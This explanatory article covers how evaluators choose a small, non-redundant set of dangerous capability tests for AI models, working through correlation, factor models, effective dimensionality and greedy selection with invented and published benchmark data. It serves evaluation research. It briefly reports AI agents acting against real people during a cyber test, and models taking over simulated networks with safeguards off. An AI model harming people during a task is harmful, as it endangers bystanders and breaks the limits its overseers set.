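# Choosing a small, non-redundant set of dangerous capability evaluations

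## What the evaluations are for and why evaluators want fewer

A dangerous capability evaluation is a test of whether an AI model can do, or substantially help with, something that could cause severe harm. Most of these tests concern cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, or AI research without human supervision. Developers run them on their own models before release, and government institutes and independent testing companies run them too, usually because a developer has agreed to give them access. The work is slow and expensive, and scores on different tests tend to rise and fall together. A model that beats its predecessor at hacking will probably also beat it at biology questions. Evaluators and statisticians therefore ask whether a few well-chosen tests could replace a large collection, and what those few would miss.

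The evaluations measure what a model is able to do, whether or not it would agree to do it. A model that refuses to write malware may still be able to, and somebody may find a way round the refusal, so evaluators often test a version with its safeguards switched off. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from a Washington think tank, calls a skill dangerous only if it weakens some obstacle on a credible route to harm. An explanation of uranium enrichment, for example, does little for a person who has no centrifuges. On this view, an evaluator should find out how much a model adds to what a particular person or group could already do.

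### Questions, tasks and human trials

The cheapest evaluations are multiple-choice knowledge tests, which a computer can mark. LAB-Bench, for example, contains questions about laboratory protocols, DNA sequences and the biology literature. Such tests cover facts and short problems. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) points out that they leave out the manual skill that laboratory work demands.

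An agentic task gives the model tools, such as a command line, and lets it act over many steps. One example is The Last Ones, a simulated company network that the model must take over in 32 steps. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that a human expert would need about 20 hours for it. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI then built harder networks. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that those two OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards off, solved the hardest network in every completed run, and that GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it.

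The third kind of evaluation is a trial that compares people who have the model with people who do not. Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and large language models (LLMs). Over eight weeks, the participants worked without guidance on tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. Only 5.2% of the LLM group completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% of the internet group, a difference that chance could easily explain. With so few successes, the trial could not rule out a moderate benefit. A later pooled analysis estimated the LLM group's success on a typical task at about 1.4 times the internet group's, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

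Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found a very different result on computer-based biology tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, novices with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with the internet alone. An evaluator who had run only one of these two trials would have predicted the other's result poorly, even though both studied novices using LLMs for biology.

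### What happens at a threshold

Developers run these tests to decide whether a model has reached a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a developer or regulator requires extra safeguards. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind does this. Staff first describe plausible ways someone could cause severe harm with a model. They then write tasks that represent the abilities such a person would need, and tie each threshold to a specific score on those tasks.

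If the model scores below the line, the developer can argue that it can't do the harm and needs no mitigation. If it scores above, the developer trains the model to refuse harmful requests, monitors how people use it, and may restrict access to vetted customers. The developer also guards the model's weights, the learned numbers someone would need to run a stolen copy. Testers then attack these defences to see whether they work.

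Failing to detect that a model has crossed a dangerous capability threshold is worse than raising a false alarm. A false alarm costs money and annoys customers, but a missed crossing defeats the purpose of the safeguards, and nobody may notice until someone misuses the model.

### A small score matrix

An item is one question or task within an evaluation. The suite is all the evaluations an evaluator can choose from, and the portfolio is the subset they run on a model. A score matrix holds the results, with models as rows and items or evaluations as columns. In the invented example below, each number is the percentage of items that a model passed.

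| Model | Biology quiz | Lab troubleshooting | Short hacking tasks | Network attack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 20 | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| B | 40 | 45 | 40 | 55 | 45 |
| C | 60 | 60 | 60 | 40 | 55 |
| D | 80 | 85 | 70 | 45 | 70 |

Variance measures how widely the models' scores on a test spread. It is the average of the squared distances between each model's score and the mean. On the biology quiz, the mean is 50 and the distances are −30, −10, 10 and 30, so the variance is 500. On the short hacking tasks it is 250, because the scores are closer together.

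If every model passed every item, the variance would be zero and the test could no longer distinguish the models. Cyber tests have come close to this. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published by the AI Security Institute in May 2026, reports that two models succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks in the institute's suite of narrow cyber problems, even under a tight limit on how much text they could process. The variance is also zero when every model fails every item, but a safety evaluator may have good reason to keep running such a test to see when a model first succeeds.

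Correlation describes how closely two tests move together, on a scale from −1 to 1. For each model, multiply its distance from the mean on one test by its distance on the other, and average the products. Then divide by the square root of the product of the two variances. For the quiz and the short hacking tasks this gives 350 / √(500 × 250), or 0.99: whoever knows a model's quiz score can predict its hacking score almost exactly. The quiz and the network attack correlate at only 0.6, mainly because of model B, which does worse than C and D on everything else and better than both at attacking a network. (Four models are far too few for a trustworthy correlation, but they keep the arithmetic short.)

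### Time, access and money

According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026), some outside evaluators said that developers now gave them days with a new model instead of weeks. Researchers often had to share a single connection to the model with other testers and reached a request limit before they could finish a thorough test. The cyber tests were also using more and more computing power.

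Harder tests also cost more to build. A client asked the testing company EquiStamp for a tougher version of a well-known cyber benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit serious unpublished vulnerabilities. EquiStamp's chief executive told Axios that doing this responsibly meant buying such vulnerabilities on the exploit market for $50,000 to $100,000 each, in competition with the Russian and North Korean governments.

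Evaluators were given little time even before that report. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the external evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about one week, although the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. They argue that with three weeks or less, evaluators usually cannot design new tests, adapt old ones or rerun those that failed, and so find only the obvious problems.

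Some outsiders now get much more time. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months inside OpenAI, but to study whether models subvert their own alignment or control rather than what they can do. Evaluators also lose time to accidents. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests after AI agents acted against real people during one of them, and resumed most of its work only around the start of October.

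A single attempt at a cyber task is cheap. The AI Security Institute's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports an average cost of around $10 and a maximum below $60, with a budget of 50 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the quickest successful attack on Zero Energy took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. But at $10 an attempt, a suite of 100 tasks with ten attempts at each would cost $10,000 for one model, and developers produce several versions of a model before they release it.

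Most published prices for complete runs come from benchmarks of general capability, not from tests of dangerous capability. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) collects many of them. One evaluation on PaperBench, in which an agent must reproduce 20 machine-learning papers, costs about $9,500. The team behind the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of AI agents, spent about $40,000 to run nine models through nine benchmarks once each, and eight runs of each would cost about $320,000. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) records that the team left one model out of one benchmark after estimating that it would cost about $20,000. In *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, Cottier guesses that a whole programme of thorough and timely testing would cost millions of dollars a year. A leading developer could easily afford that, but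 a university group or a small nonprofit could not.

The main drawback of human trials is that they are slow. Hong and colleagues scheduled 39 four-hour laboratory sessions for each participant, a total of 156 hours. The sessions took eight weeks, twice the European code's 20 business days, and the paper appeared six months after the last one.

For cyber tasks, dropping tests that duplicate one another looks like a better way to save money than keeping every test and giving the model fewer tokens on each, since the remaining tests can then run at full length. AISI found that about 8% of its tasks were solved only when it raised the budget from 10 to 50 million tokens. It warns that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, enough to cross a threshold. On simulated network attacks, a tenfold larger budget improved performance by up to 59%, according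 to *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*. The possible savings from dropping tests depend heavily on the kind of test. According to Hugging Face's summary, researchers have cut the cost of fixed question sets by a factor of 100 to 200 while keeping nearly the same ranking of models, but the cost of agentic benchmarks only by a factor of 2 to 3.5.

### Keeping a score, a ranking or a decision

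Ling, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Testing Too Much?*, a survey of 119 papers, give the problem a common form. Let U be everything in the full evaluation: all the items, agent runs or human judgements. Some rule, such as averaging, turns the results on U into a full result θ. The evaluator runs only a subset S of U. A second rule turns the results on S, together with any other information to hand (earlier models' scores, for instance), into an estimate θ̂ of the full result. The aim is

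L(θ̂, θ) ≤ ε, while C(S) < C(U)

where C is the cost, L measures how far the estimate lies from the full result, and ε is the largest error that the evaluator will accept.

The right choice of L depends on what the evaluator wants to learn. For a score, L is the gap between the estimated average and the true one. For a ranking, L could be the number of pairs of models that the estimate puts in the wrong order. Ling and colleagues define L for these two cases. For a decision about whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, L is 0 if the developer reaches the same verdict as it would have after the full evaluation and 1 otherwise. The evaluator may well want L to be larger for a missed crossing than for a false alarm.

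A portfolio can pass on the first two counts and fail on the third. Suppose an evaluator of the four invented models can run only two tests, picks the biology quiz and the short hacking tasks, and accepts an error of five points. Models A to D average 25, 40, 60 and 75 on those two tests, and 20, 45, 55 and 70 on the full suite. Every estimate is within five points of the full-suite average, and the ranking is the same.

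Suppose any model that scores 50 or more on the network attack needs extra safeguards. Only B does, with 55. On the two tests that the evaluator ran, B is the second-weakest of the four models and gives no cause for concern. The best-fitting straight line from quiz scores to network attack scores predicts 33 for B and 51 for D. A developer relying on it would restrict D, whose actual score is below the threshold, and release B without the safeguards it needs. B's skill at attacking networks is a simple example of a narrow hazard, a dangerous ability that a model's general level does not predict.

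If the evaluator had paired the quiz with the network attack, the ranking would again have been correct. The estimate for D would have been 62.5 instead of 70, an error that exceeds the five-point limit, so this portfolio is worse judged by scores. But it would have got all four safeguard decisions right, because it includes the test the rule depends on.

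## Redundancy, common factors and what is left over

An evaluation is redundant to the degree that results on the other evaluations predict its results, for a stated population of models. For the invented models A to D, the biology quiz and the short hacking tasks are almost completely redundant. If a fifth model had learned a lot of biology but no computing, results on the two tests would no longer agree, even with the same questions.

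Redundancy is a property of scores, so reading the questions is a poor way to find it. MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, covers 14 subjects, including biology and economics. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) found that the average correlation between model rankings in different subjects was 0.95, and that the correlation between mathematics and physics was 0.99. Once an evaluator has a model's score in one subject, the other 13 scores add very little information.

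Tests with similar content can also give different results. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) grouped 44 tasks by how their scores moved together across 60 models. GPQA and TriviaQA both consist of questions with short answers, but GPQA was grouped with graduate-level reasoning and TriviaQA with tasks about long documents. A summarising task and a mathematics test landed in the same group, perhaps because small inaccuracies matter a lot in both. All of these tests, like the other real benchmarks analysed below, measure general capability rather than danger.

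### Three measures of redundancy

Spearman's rank correlation replaces each score with the model's rank on that test, then computes an ordinary correlation from the ranks, so it doesn't matter if one test is much harder than the other. The biology quiz and the short hacking tasks put the four invented models in the same order, so their rank correlation is 1. On the network attack the order is A, C, D, B, and the rank correlation with the quiz is only 0.4.

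Comparing tests in pairs can hide redundancy. Suppose a model's score on a network attack is the sum of two uncorrelated skills that vary equally across models, and the suite has a separate test of each skill. The network attack score would correlate at about 0.71 with each test, which looks like a moderate overlap, even though the two tests together would predict it perfectly.

A regression on all the other tests catches such cases. The usual summary is R², the share of a test's variance that the regression reproduces:

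R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared distances from the mean)

In the invented matrix, a straight line predicting network attack scores from quiz scores has an R² of 0.36. That figure overstates how well the quiz predicts, because the evaluator fitted the line to all four models, including the one whose score they wanted to predict. A fairer method leaves out each model in turn, fits the line to the rest and predicts the missing score. Without model B, the line predicts 24 for B instead of 33, and B's actual score is 55. Over all four models, R² drops to about −2.2, so the predictions are much worse than guessing the average every time. Adding more tests to the regression makes the overstatement worse, because a regression with as many coefficients as models can usually fit the known scores perfectly and still be useless for a new model.

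Effective dimensionality gives one number for the whole suite. First standardise the scores so that each test has a variance of 1. Then find the weighted sum of the tests on which the models differ most, with the squared weights adding up to 1. The variance of that sum is the first eigenvalue, λ₁. The second eigenvalue is the largest variance of any such sum that is uncorrelated with the first one, and so on, until there are as many eigenvalues as tests. They always add up to the number of tests. The formula is

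effective dimensionality = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

If six tests all correlate with one another at 0.8, the first eigenvalue of their correlation matrix is 1 + 5 × 0.8 = 5.0, and the other five are 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 each. The eigenvalues sum to 6, which squared is 36, and their squares sum to 25 + 5 × 0.04 = 25.2. Dividing 36 by 25.2 gives about 1.43, so by this measure the six tests are equivalent to about one and a half unrelated ones. The result would be 6 if the tests were unrelated and 1 if their standardised scores were identical.

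An evaluator can also remove one test at a time and see how much the effective dimensionality changes. Five tests that correlate at 0.8 have an effective dimensionality of 1.40. Adding a sixth test of the same kind raises it to 1.43, while adding one unrelated to the others raises it to 1.91. The unrelated test adds only about half a dimension because the measure squares the eigenvalues, which gives most of the weight to the largest one.

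For standardised scores, the formula becomes k / (1 + (k − 1)m), where k is the number of tests and m is the average squared correlation between pairs. It measures average overlap and does not identify which test to keep. Sha and Zhao recommend it only for screening. It gave numbers that were too high when they applied it to single pass-or-fail items. For BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 programming tasks, the formula gave 29, but only about eight dimensions were stronger than chance would produce, and two or three reappeared when they split the models into halves.

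Sha and Zhao also used the measure to test whether varied subject matter makes a benchmark broader. A hundred BigCodeBench tasks that all relied on one software library had an effective dimensionality of about 18, and a hundred tasks drawn from seven libraries had about 19. When they picked the hundred tasks with the most similar patterns of passes and failures, the figure fell to about 10.

### The factor model

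The factor model explains correlations by supposing that a few unobserved quantities, the common factors, drive many scores at once. For one AI model, it says that

x = Λf + s + e

Here x is the list of the model's standardised scores, and f is the list of its levels on the common factors. Λ is a table of loadings, each of which is the number of standard deviations by which a score rises when a factor rises by one standard deviation. The list s holds the part of each score that is specific to that test and would recur if the evaluator ran the test again. The list e holds the part that would not recur, such as the effect of a lucky guess or a tool crash.

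The model assumes that factors, specific parts and errors are unrelated to one another, and that the specific parts of different tests are also unrelated. Two tests can then correlate only through the common factors. If there is one common factor and the tests have loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 on it, their correlation is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56.

A test's shared variance, or communality, is the square of its loading, or the sum of the squares if there are several uncorrelated factors. For example, suppose a test has a loading of 0.8 on a single factor and a reliability of 0.90. Reliability is the correlation between two runs of the test on the same models, so 90% of the variance recurs. The shared variance is 0.8² = 0.64. The specific variance, which recurs but isn't shared, is 0.90 − 0.64 = 0.26. The remaining 0.10 is error variance.

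Even an evaluator who knew every model's exact level on the common factor could explain at most 64% of the variance on this test. Another 26% is specific to the test, so an evaluator who drops it can't recover that variance from the other tests. Safety evaluators should worry about losing specific variance because it would include any narrow hazard that only one test in the suite detects.

### Why one run is not enough

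With one score per model on each test, the evaluator can work out the loading, and so the shared variance of 0.64, from the correlations between tests, but can't split the remaining 0.36 into specific variance and error. Another test might have the same loading of 0.8 but a reliability of only 0.70, giving it a specific variance of 0.06 and an error variance of 0.30. Both tests would have the same correlations with the rest of the suite. Dropping the reliable one would lose a quarter of the differences it measures, while dropping the unreliable one would lose almost nothing repeatable.

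Running each test a second time separates the two cases. The factor and the specific part are the same in both runs, while the errors are unrelated, so the covariance between the runs is 0.64 + 0.26 = 0.90 for the reliable test and 0.64 + 0.06 = 0.70 for the unreliable one. Results on individual items from a single run can reveal some of the error, because they show how much the total depends on which questions were included, but not how much it would change if the evaluator started again with a different prompt.

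Adachi, in *Factor Analysis Procedures Revisited from the Comprehensive Model*, writes the common, specific and error parts separately, as in the equation above, but much applied work merges the specific and error parts. Maimon and colleagues treat everything unique to one task as noise and count its removal as an advantage, since the factors then carry over better to new tasks. That's reasonable for building a broad profile of a model's skills, but it would discard the evidence of a narrow hazard.

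Navasardyan and Davtyan (2026) faced this difficulty in *A Statistical Audit of Physical-AI Benchmark Redundancy*, which examines "physical AI" tests of the visual and spatial reasoning a robot needs. They collected the scores of 51 models on 12 benchmarks, running 159 of the missing evaluations themselves, and then predicted each benchmark from the other 11, leaving out one model at a time. R² ranged from 0.73 for Where2Place, in which a model points to a suitable spot in an image, to 0.32 for RealWorldQA, a set of questions about real-world scenes. They interpreted the low values as a sign that those benchmarks add something distinct, but acknowledged that noise could also produce them. Distinguishing the two explanations would require repeated runs with varied prompts, random seeds and rules for reading the answers.

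The estimate of a test's specific variance depends on what evaluators vary when they repeat the test. If an awkwardly worded prompt lowers the scores of the same models every time, that effect counts as specific variance, although it has nothing to do with an ability. Evaluators who repeat a test with the same prompt will therefore overestimate how much unique information it provides.

Repeating a test matters more when the test is agentic. Claude Mythos Preview had a 30% success rate on AISI's 32-step network attack, so a single attempt would probably have failed. An evaluator who made only one attempt per model might have concluded that the test was mostly noise.

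### Components, factors and chance

Many benchmark studies use principal component analysis (PCA) instead of factor analysis. A principal component is a weighted sum of the test scores, and its variance is an eigenvalue. Because it is computed from the scores, it includes some of each test's specific variance and error, whereas a common factor accounts only for what the tests share.

If six tests all correlate at 0.8, the first component accounts for 5.0 / 6, or 83%, of the total variance. A single factor with loadings of √0.8, about 0.89, reproduces the same correlations but explains 80%. The gap widens when the correlations are weaker. At a correlation of 0.2, the first component would still account for 33% of the variance, while a single factor would explain 20%. Some papers instead report a share of the common variance, which tends to be higher because the total excludes specific variance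 and error. If a researcher extracts only one factor, its share of the common variance is 100% by definition.

Researchers also need to decide how many factors are real. In a finite sample, even unrelated tests correlate a little by chance, so the first eigenvalue of their correlation matrix is above 1. In parallel analysis, researchers generate many random score matrices of the same size and compute their eigenvalues. They keep a factor only if its eigenvalue is larger than the eigenvalue of the same rank in nearly all of the random matrices, usually 95% of them.

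Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, applied the method to 96 model configurations, each a model at one reasoning-effort setting, with scores on all of 12 benchmarks. The scores came from a leaderboard published by the company Artificial Analysis in July 2026. The first eigenvalue was 9.53, above the 1.79 threshold from random data. The second was 0.91, below its threshold of 1.57, so parallel analysis kept one factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) also reports a single factor, which explained 75% of the total variance across 156 models on 10 benchmarks. Those scores also come from Artificial Analysis, so the second finding supports the first less than a finding from independent data would.

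### How much real benchmarks overlap

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, computed rank correlations between 15 benchmarks, using only pairs with at least five models in common. The median correlation was 0.73. Epoch also sorted the benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other, and the median was 0.79 within a category and 0.68 across categories. An evaluator who knows that two tests are both about coding can therefore infer little about how closely they agree. These numbers are rough, because five models are very few for a correlation and different pairs of benchmarks cover different models.

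Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* separately applied PCA to benchmarks created since 2023 and models with scores on at least eight of them, estimating missing scores from similar models. The first component captured about half the variance. Its published weights, which make up most of the total, were all positive and fairly even. The second component was only borderline under parallel analysis. It gave positive weight to agentic tests, such as operating a computer, and negative weight to visual tests and very hard mathematics. This component is called "Claudiness" because its five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude. The five lowest were all OpenAI models.

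This second component is weak, and the models it was found in are several generations old. It is still relevant to dangerous capability evaluations because the tests that departed from the general pattern were mainly agentic. If that still holds, an evaluator who keeps only question-and-answer tests will miss some of the differences between developers' models.

Sha and Zhao studied many more models but fewer benchmarks. They analysed 4,576 models on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked openly released models by their average on six benchmarks. The six scores had an effective dimensionality of about 1.7. In seven narrower groups of models, such as a single family or a range of sizes, it varied from 1.49 to 2.20. The most strongly correlated pair was MMLU-Pro and BBH (a collection of difficult reasoning tasks), with a rank correlation of 0.96. Removing MMLU-Pro changed the effective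 dimensionality by less than 0.02.

Removing IFEval changed it by 0.30, more than removing any other benchmark did. IFEval checks whether a model obeys instructions that a program can verify, such as a word limit. Sha and Zhao call IFEval the only irreplaceable member of the suite because it correlates least with the others (0.32 with MuSR, a test of reasoning about long stories).

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, suggest that IFEval stood apart because developers could raise a model's score on it without making the model better at everything else. They fitted a general factor, plus a separate factor for each benchmark, to the answers of more than 4,000 models on the same leaderboard. Larger models scored higher on the general factor. On the part of IFEval that the general factor did not explain, size had no significant effect, but tuning a model to follow instructions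 made a large difference.

Whether a benchmark is irreplaceable depends on the other five benchmarks and on the models tested, and the result would change if the leaderboard added another test of following instructions. IFEval is irreplaceable even though it doesn't measure a dangerous capability. Effective dimensionality measures how much a test differs from the others, and an evaluator has to decide separately whether the difference matters.

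### Few factors do not mean few abilities

These results don't support the conclusion that language models have only one or two abilities and that one or two tests would therefore be enough.

Factor analysis works on differences between models, so an ability that every model in the sample has, or that none has, can't show up as a factor.

An ability that only one test measures can't show up as a common factor either. In Zhu's data, a factor beyond the first needed an eigenvalue above 1.57. A test unrelated to the other 11 would contribute an eigenvalue of about 1, so parallel analysis would still report one factor, and the ability would be part of the specific variance even if it was real. If the leaderboard had included three tests of that ability, a second factor might well have appeared. The number of factors therefore depends on which tests people have chosen to build.

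The number of factors also depends on the rule for counting them. Maimon and colleagues kept eight, using a looser rule that accepts eigenvalues above 1 and a requirement that the factors explain 85% of the variance. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, used parallel analysis on 19 subtasks of BBH and found five. BenchPress, a method for filling in missing benchmark scores, treats the table of scores as roughly two-dimensional, and researchers who studied refusal and truthfulness benchmarks found three factors. These counts come from different questions about different tests, and none of them is the number of things a language model can do.

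Zhu's study checks more directly whether a single average misses useful information. Four of its 12 benchmarks are "economic" tests, which imitate paid professional work or the use of tools over many steps. These four formed no separate factor under parallel analysis, a rule for counting factors. Zhu then hid one of the four at a time and predicted its scores from the other 11 benchmarks. A plain average of the 11 explained 77% of the variance in the hidden scores, and a three-factor summary explained 81%. With the linear methods that predicted best, this improvement was small but unlikely to be due to chance. With methods based on decision trees, the average did better. So the scores probably contained some useful information that the average missed, even though the economic tests formed no separate factor.

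Overall rankings can also hide weak results on individual tests. The model with the best average on the Open LLM Leaderboard placed 441st in MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. When Sha and Zhao weighted the six scores at random, a different model led in 38% of the draws. Although the six tests had an effective dimensionality of less than two, a model could still be very good overall and mediocre at something in particular, the reverse of the invented model B.

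### Models released years apart

Some of the agreement between benchmarks comes from comparing old models with new ones. Suppose two tests have nothing in common except that models improve on both every year. The average on each test is 30 in the first year, 50 in the second and 70 in the third. Within any one year, scores on each test have a standard deviation of 5, and the two sets of scores are uncorrelated. The variance between years is about 267 and the variance within a year is 25, so the correlation over all three years is 267 / (267 + 25), or about 0.91. A buyer or regulator comparing models from the same year would find no correlation between the tests.

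Epoch AI mentions this problem with its own correlations. One of its benchmarks, METR Time Horizons, measures the length of tasks a model can complete and includes models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Models that far apart would rank in the same order on almost any test. Epoch AI notes that this helps explain why benchmarks correlate highly even when today's leading models differ on them.

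Several researchers have tried to remove the effect. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, subtracted a straight-line trend over time from 19 models' scores on each of five benchmarks, and the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. Zhu made a similar adjustment, and the first factor's share of the common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the uncertainty range for that drop included zero. Kearns adjusted for model size instead of date, and the average correlation between subtasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

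On these figures, time and model growth explain part of the overlap, but a good deal remains. The part they explain still reflects real progress, because newer models are better, and Zhu points out that the date stands in for real improvements in data and training. The trend can help an evaluator predict whether next year's model will beat this year's on some test, but not tell two new models apart.

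Navasardyan and Davtyan adjusted for something closer to general ability. They computed the first component of nine benchmarks that tested skills other than physical reasoning, such as reading documents and answering science questions. This component had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the first component of the 12 physical benchmarks. After they removed it from each physical benchmark, the average correlation between pairs fell from 0.49 to 0.25, and the number of pairs correlated above 0.5 fell from 34 to 6.

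Where2Place and another pointing test, RefSpatial-Bench, had a correlation of 0.86 before the adjustment for general ability and 0.80 after it, so they seem to measure the same particular skill. Other pairs that had looked similar had little in common after the adjustment. Duplicate tests also distorted the overall ranking. When Navasardyan and Davtyan merged the pointing tests into one and did the same with another close pair, 22 of the 51 models moved by three places or more.

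### The choice of models

Two benchmarks can be positively correlated in one group of models and negatively correlated in another. Across all 4,576 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, Sha and Zhao found a correlation of about 0.5 between MATH and MuSR. In a subset of 188 better-known models, it was −0.64. Models in that subset that were better at mathematics tended to be worse at reasoning about stories, even when they compared models of equal size. An evaluator using the full set would therefore consider the tests partly redundant, while one using the subset would run both. The correlation between BBH and MMLU-Pro stayed between 0.88 and 0.97 in all seven of the narrower groups, so the case for dropping one of them is much stronger.

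A large table can also contain fewer distinct models than it seems to. Hardy and colleagues warn that many leaderboard entries are retrained, merged or compressed versions of a few original models. Versions of the same model may share its particular mix of strengths, and counting each one separately can make a correlation look far more certain than it is.

The strongest models, whose safeguards depend on dangerous capability evaluations, may be less alike than the models just below them. Sha and Zhao sorted the leaderboard by average score and looked at 500 models at a time. The effective dimensionality of the six scores fell from 2.65 among the weakest models to 1.40 in the upper middle, then rose to 2.52 at the top. They suspect that developers of the best models had used more varied training methods. Those models were the best openly released ones at the time but are far behind current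 models, so the result may not apply today. Krakauer found something similar among models released from September 2024 on, where the first component's share of the variance fell to 64%. That group had only four models, so this is very weak evidence.

### One deep ability or many separate efforts

Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the general component. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs how well a model does on tasks that look unrelated, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and developers have to work on each one, but they work on all of them at the same time because customers want models that can do everything. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either world.

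Krakauer draws a related distinction from research on human intelligence. Psychologists have long known that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and they can summarise this pattern with a single number. But they can't tell from that number whether the pattern has a single cause in the mind.

Someone choosing a portfolio needs to know which explanation is closer to the truth. If there is one deep ability, two tests that agree now should continue to agree, because no developer could raise one score without raising the other. If the abilities are separate, the tests will agree only as long as developers keep working on both. A company that spent a year training a model to break into networks could raise its score on a test of network attacks a lot and its score on a biology quiz hardly at all. A portfolio chosen the year before might include the quiz but not the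 network test, and so miss the change.

The evidence leans slightly towards separate efforts. Epoch AI interprets the second component that way, saying that Anthropic's focus on agentic coding did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. The effect of instruction tuning on IFEval is another example, and Hardy and colleagues found that the same tuning was associated with lower scores on the part of MuSR that the general factor did not explain. But these comparisons are between finished models, which differ in many ways at once, and some general improvement could still underlie them all.

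Epoch AI suggests a better test, which is to find an ability that developers have not trained for, build a new benchmark of it and see whether the scores follow the general component. But outsiders don't know what a model was trained on, so they can't be sure which abilities it wasn't trained for. Some hazardous abilities might qualify, since there is little commercial demand for help with nerve agents, for example, but much of the chemistry and biology behind them is ordinary science that developers want their models to learn.

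## Choosing which evaluations to keep

An evaluator who knows how the tests in a suite overlap still has to decide which ones to run. The usual approach is to pick a formula that scores any set of tests by how informative it is, then look for the highest-scoring set. Information theory supplies several such formulas, but they can lead to opposite choices on the same score matrix, and some of them exclude the kind of test that would reveal a narrow hazard.

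### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures how uncertain a result is before anyone has seen it. If a fraction p of models pass an item, its entropy in bits is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

An item that half the models pass has an entropy of 1 bit, the maximum for a pass-or-fail result. If one model in 30 passes, the entropy is only 0.21 bits, because always guessing "fail" would rarely be wrong. An evaluator who keeps the items with the most entropy will therefore tend to drop those that almost no model can pass, and may miss the first time a model succeeds at a dangerous task.

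Conditional entropy, H(Y | X), is the average uncertainty that remains about Y after the evaluator has seen X. Mutual information is the amount by which X reduced it:

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

Suppose half the models pass each of two items, and the two results agree for 90% of models. Knowing one result then lets you predict the other with 90% confidence. This reduces the uncertainty about the other result from 1 bit to 0.47 bits, so the mutual information is 0.53 bits.

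For whole test scores, the formulas are simplest if the scores follow a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution):

H(X) = ½ log₂(2πe σ²)

H(Y | X) = ½ log₂(2πe σ²ᵣ)

I(X; Y) = −½ log₂(1 − ρ²)

Here σ² is the variance of X, ρ is the correlation between X and Y, and σ²ᵣ is the residual variance, the variance of the errors in predicting Y from X by regression. If X stands for several tests, σ²ᵣ comes from a regression on all of them, and R² replaces ρ². A correlation of 0.81 corresponds to 0.77 bits of mutual information, and a correlation of 0.18 to only 0.02 bits.

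If scores are bell-shaped, an evaluator can calculate their mutual information from the correlations alone. Real scores bunch up near 0 and 100, so this holds only approximately. The entropy of a continuous score depends on its units and can be negative, so only differences between entropies are meaningful.

### Picking one test at a time

There are about 321 million ways to choose five tests from 133. Greedy selection avoids comparing them all:

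1. Choose an objective F, a formula that gives every portfolio a value, and start with an empty portfolio.
2. For each test outside the portfolio, work out its gain, the amount by which adding it would raise F.
3. Add the test with the largest gain.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the budget runs out.

Choosing five tests from 133 this way takes 655 calculations of F.

In an invented suite of twenty tests, the scores are standardised and share one common factor. Nineteen ordinary tests each have a loading of 0.9 on the factor, so any two of them correlate at 0.81. The twentieth, the odd test, has a loading of 0.2 and correlates at 0.18 with each of the others. It could test for a narrow hazard.

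One natural objective is the total variance explained. The evaluator regresses each of the twenty tests on the portfolio and adds up the twenty R² values. A single ordinary test explains 12.84 of the 20 units of variance, and the odd test explains 1.62, so greedy selection starts with an ordinary test.

For the next pick, a second ordinary test has a gain of 1.52, because it explains the remaining 0.34 of its own variance and improves the prediction of the 17 other ordinary tests by about 0.07 each. The odd test has a gain of 0.99, nearly all from explaining its own variance. An evaluator who can keep only two tests would therefore leave out the odd test.

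Two ordinary tests explain 72% of the suite's variance, while one ordinary test and the odd test explain 69%. The totals are close, but an evaluator who kept only the two ordinary tests would know almost nothing about the ability that the odd test measures. Those two explain less than 4% of the variance in the odd test, and even all nineteen ordinary tests would explain less than 4%.

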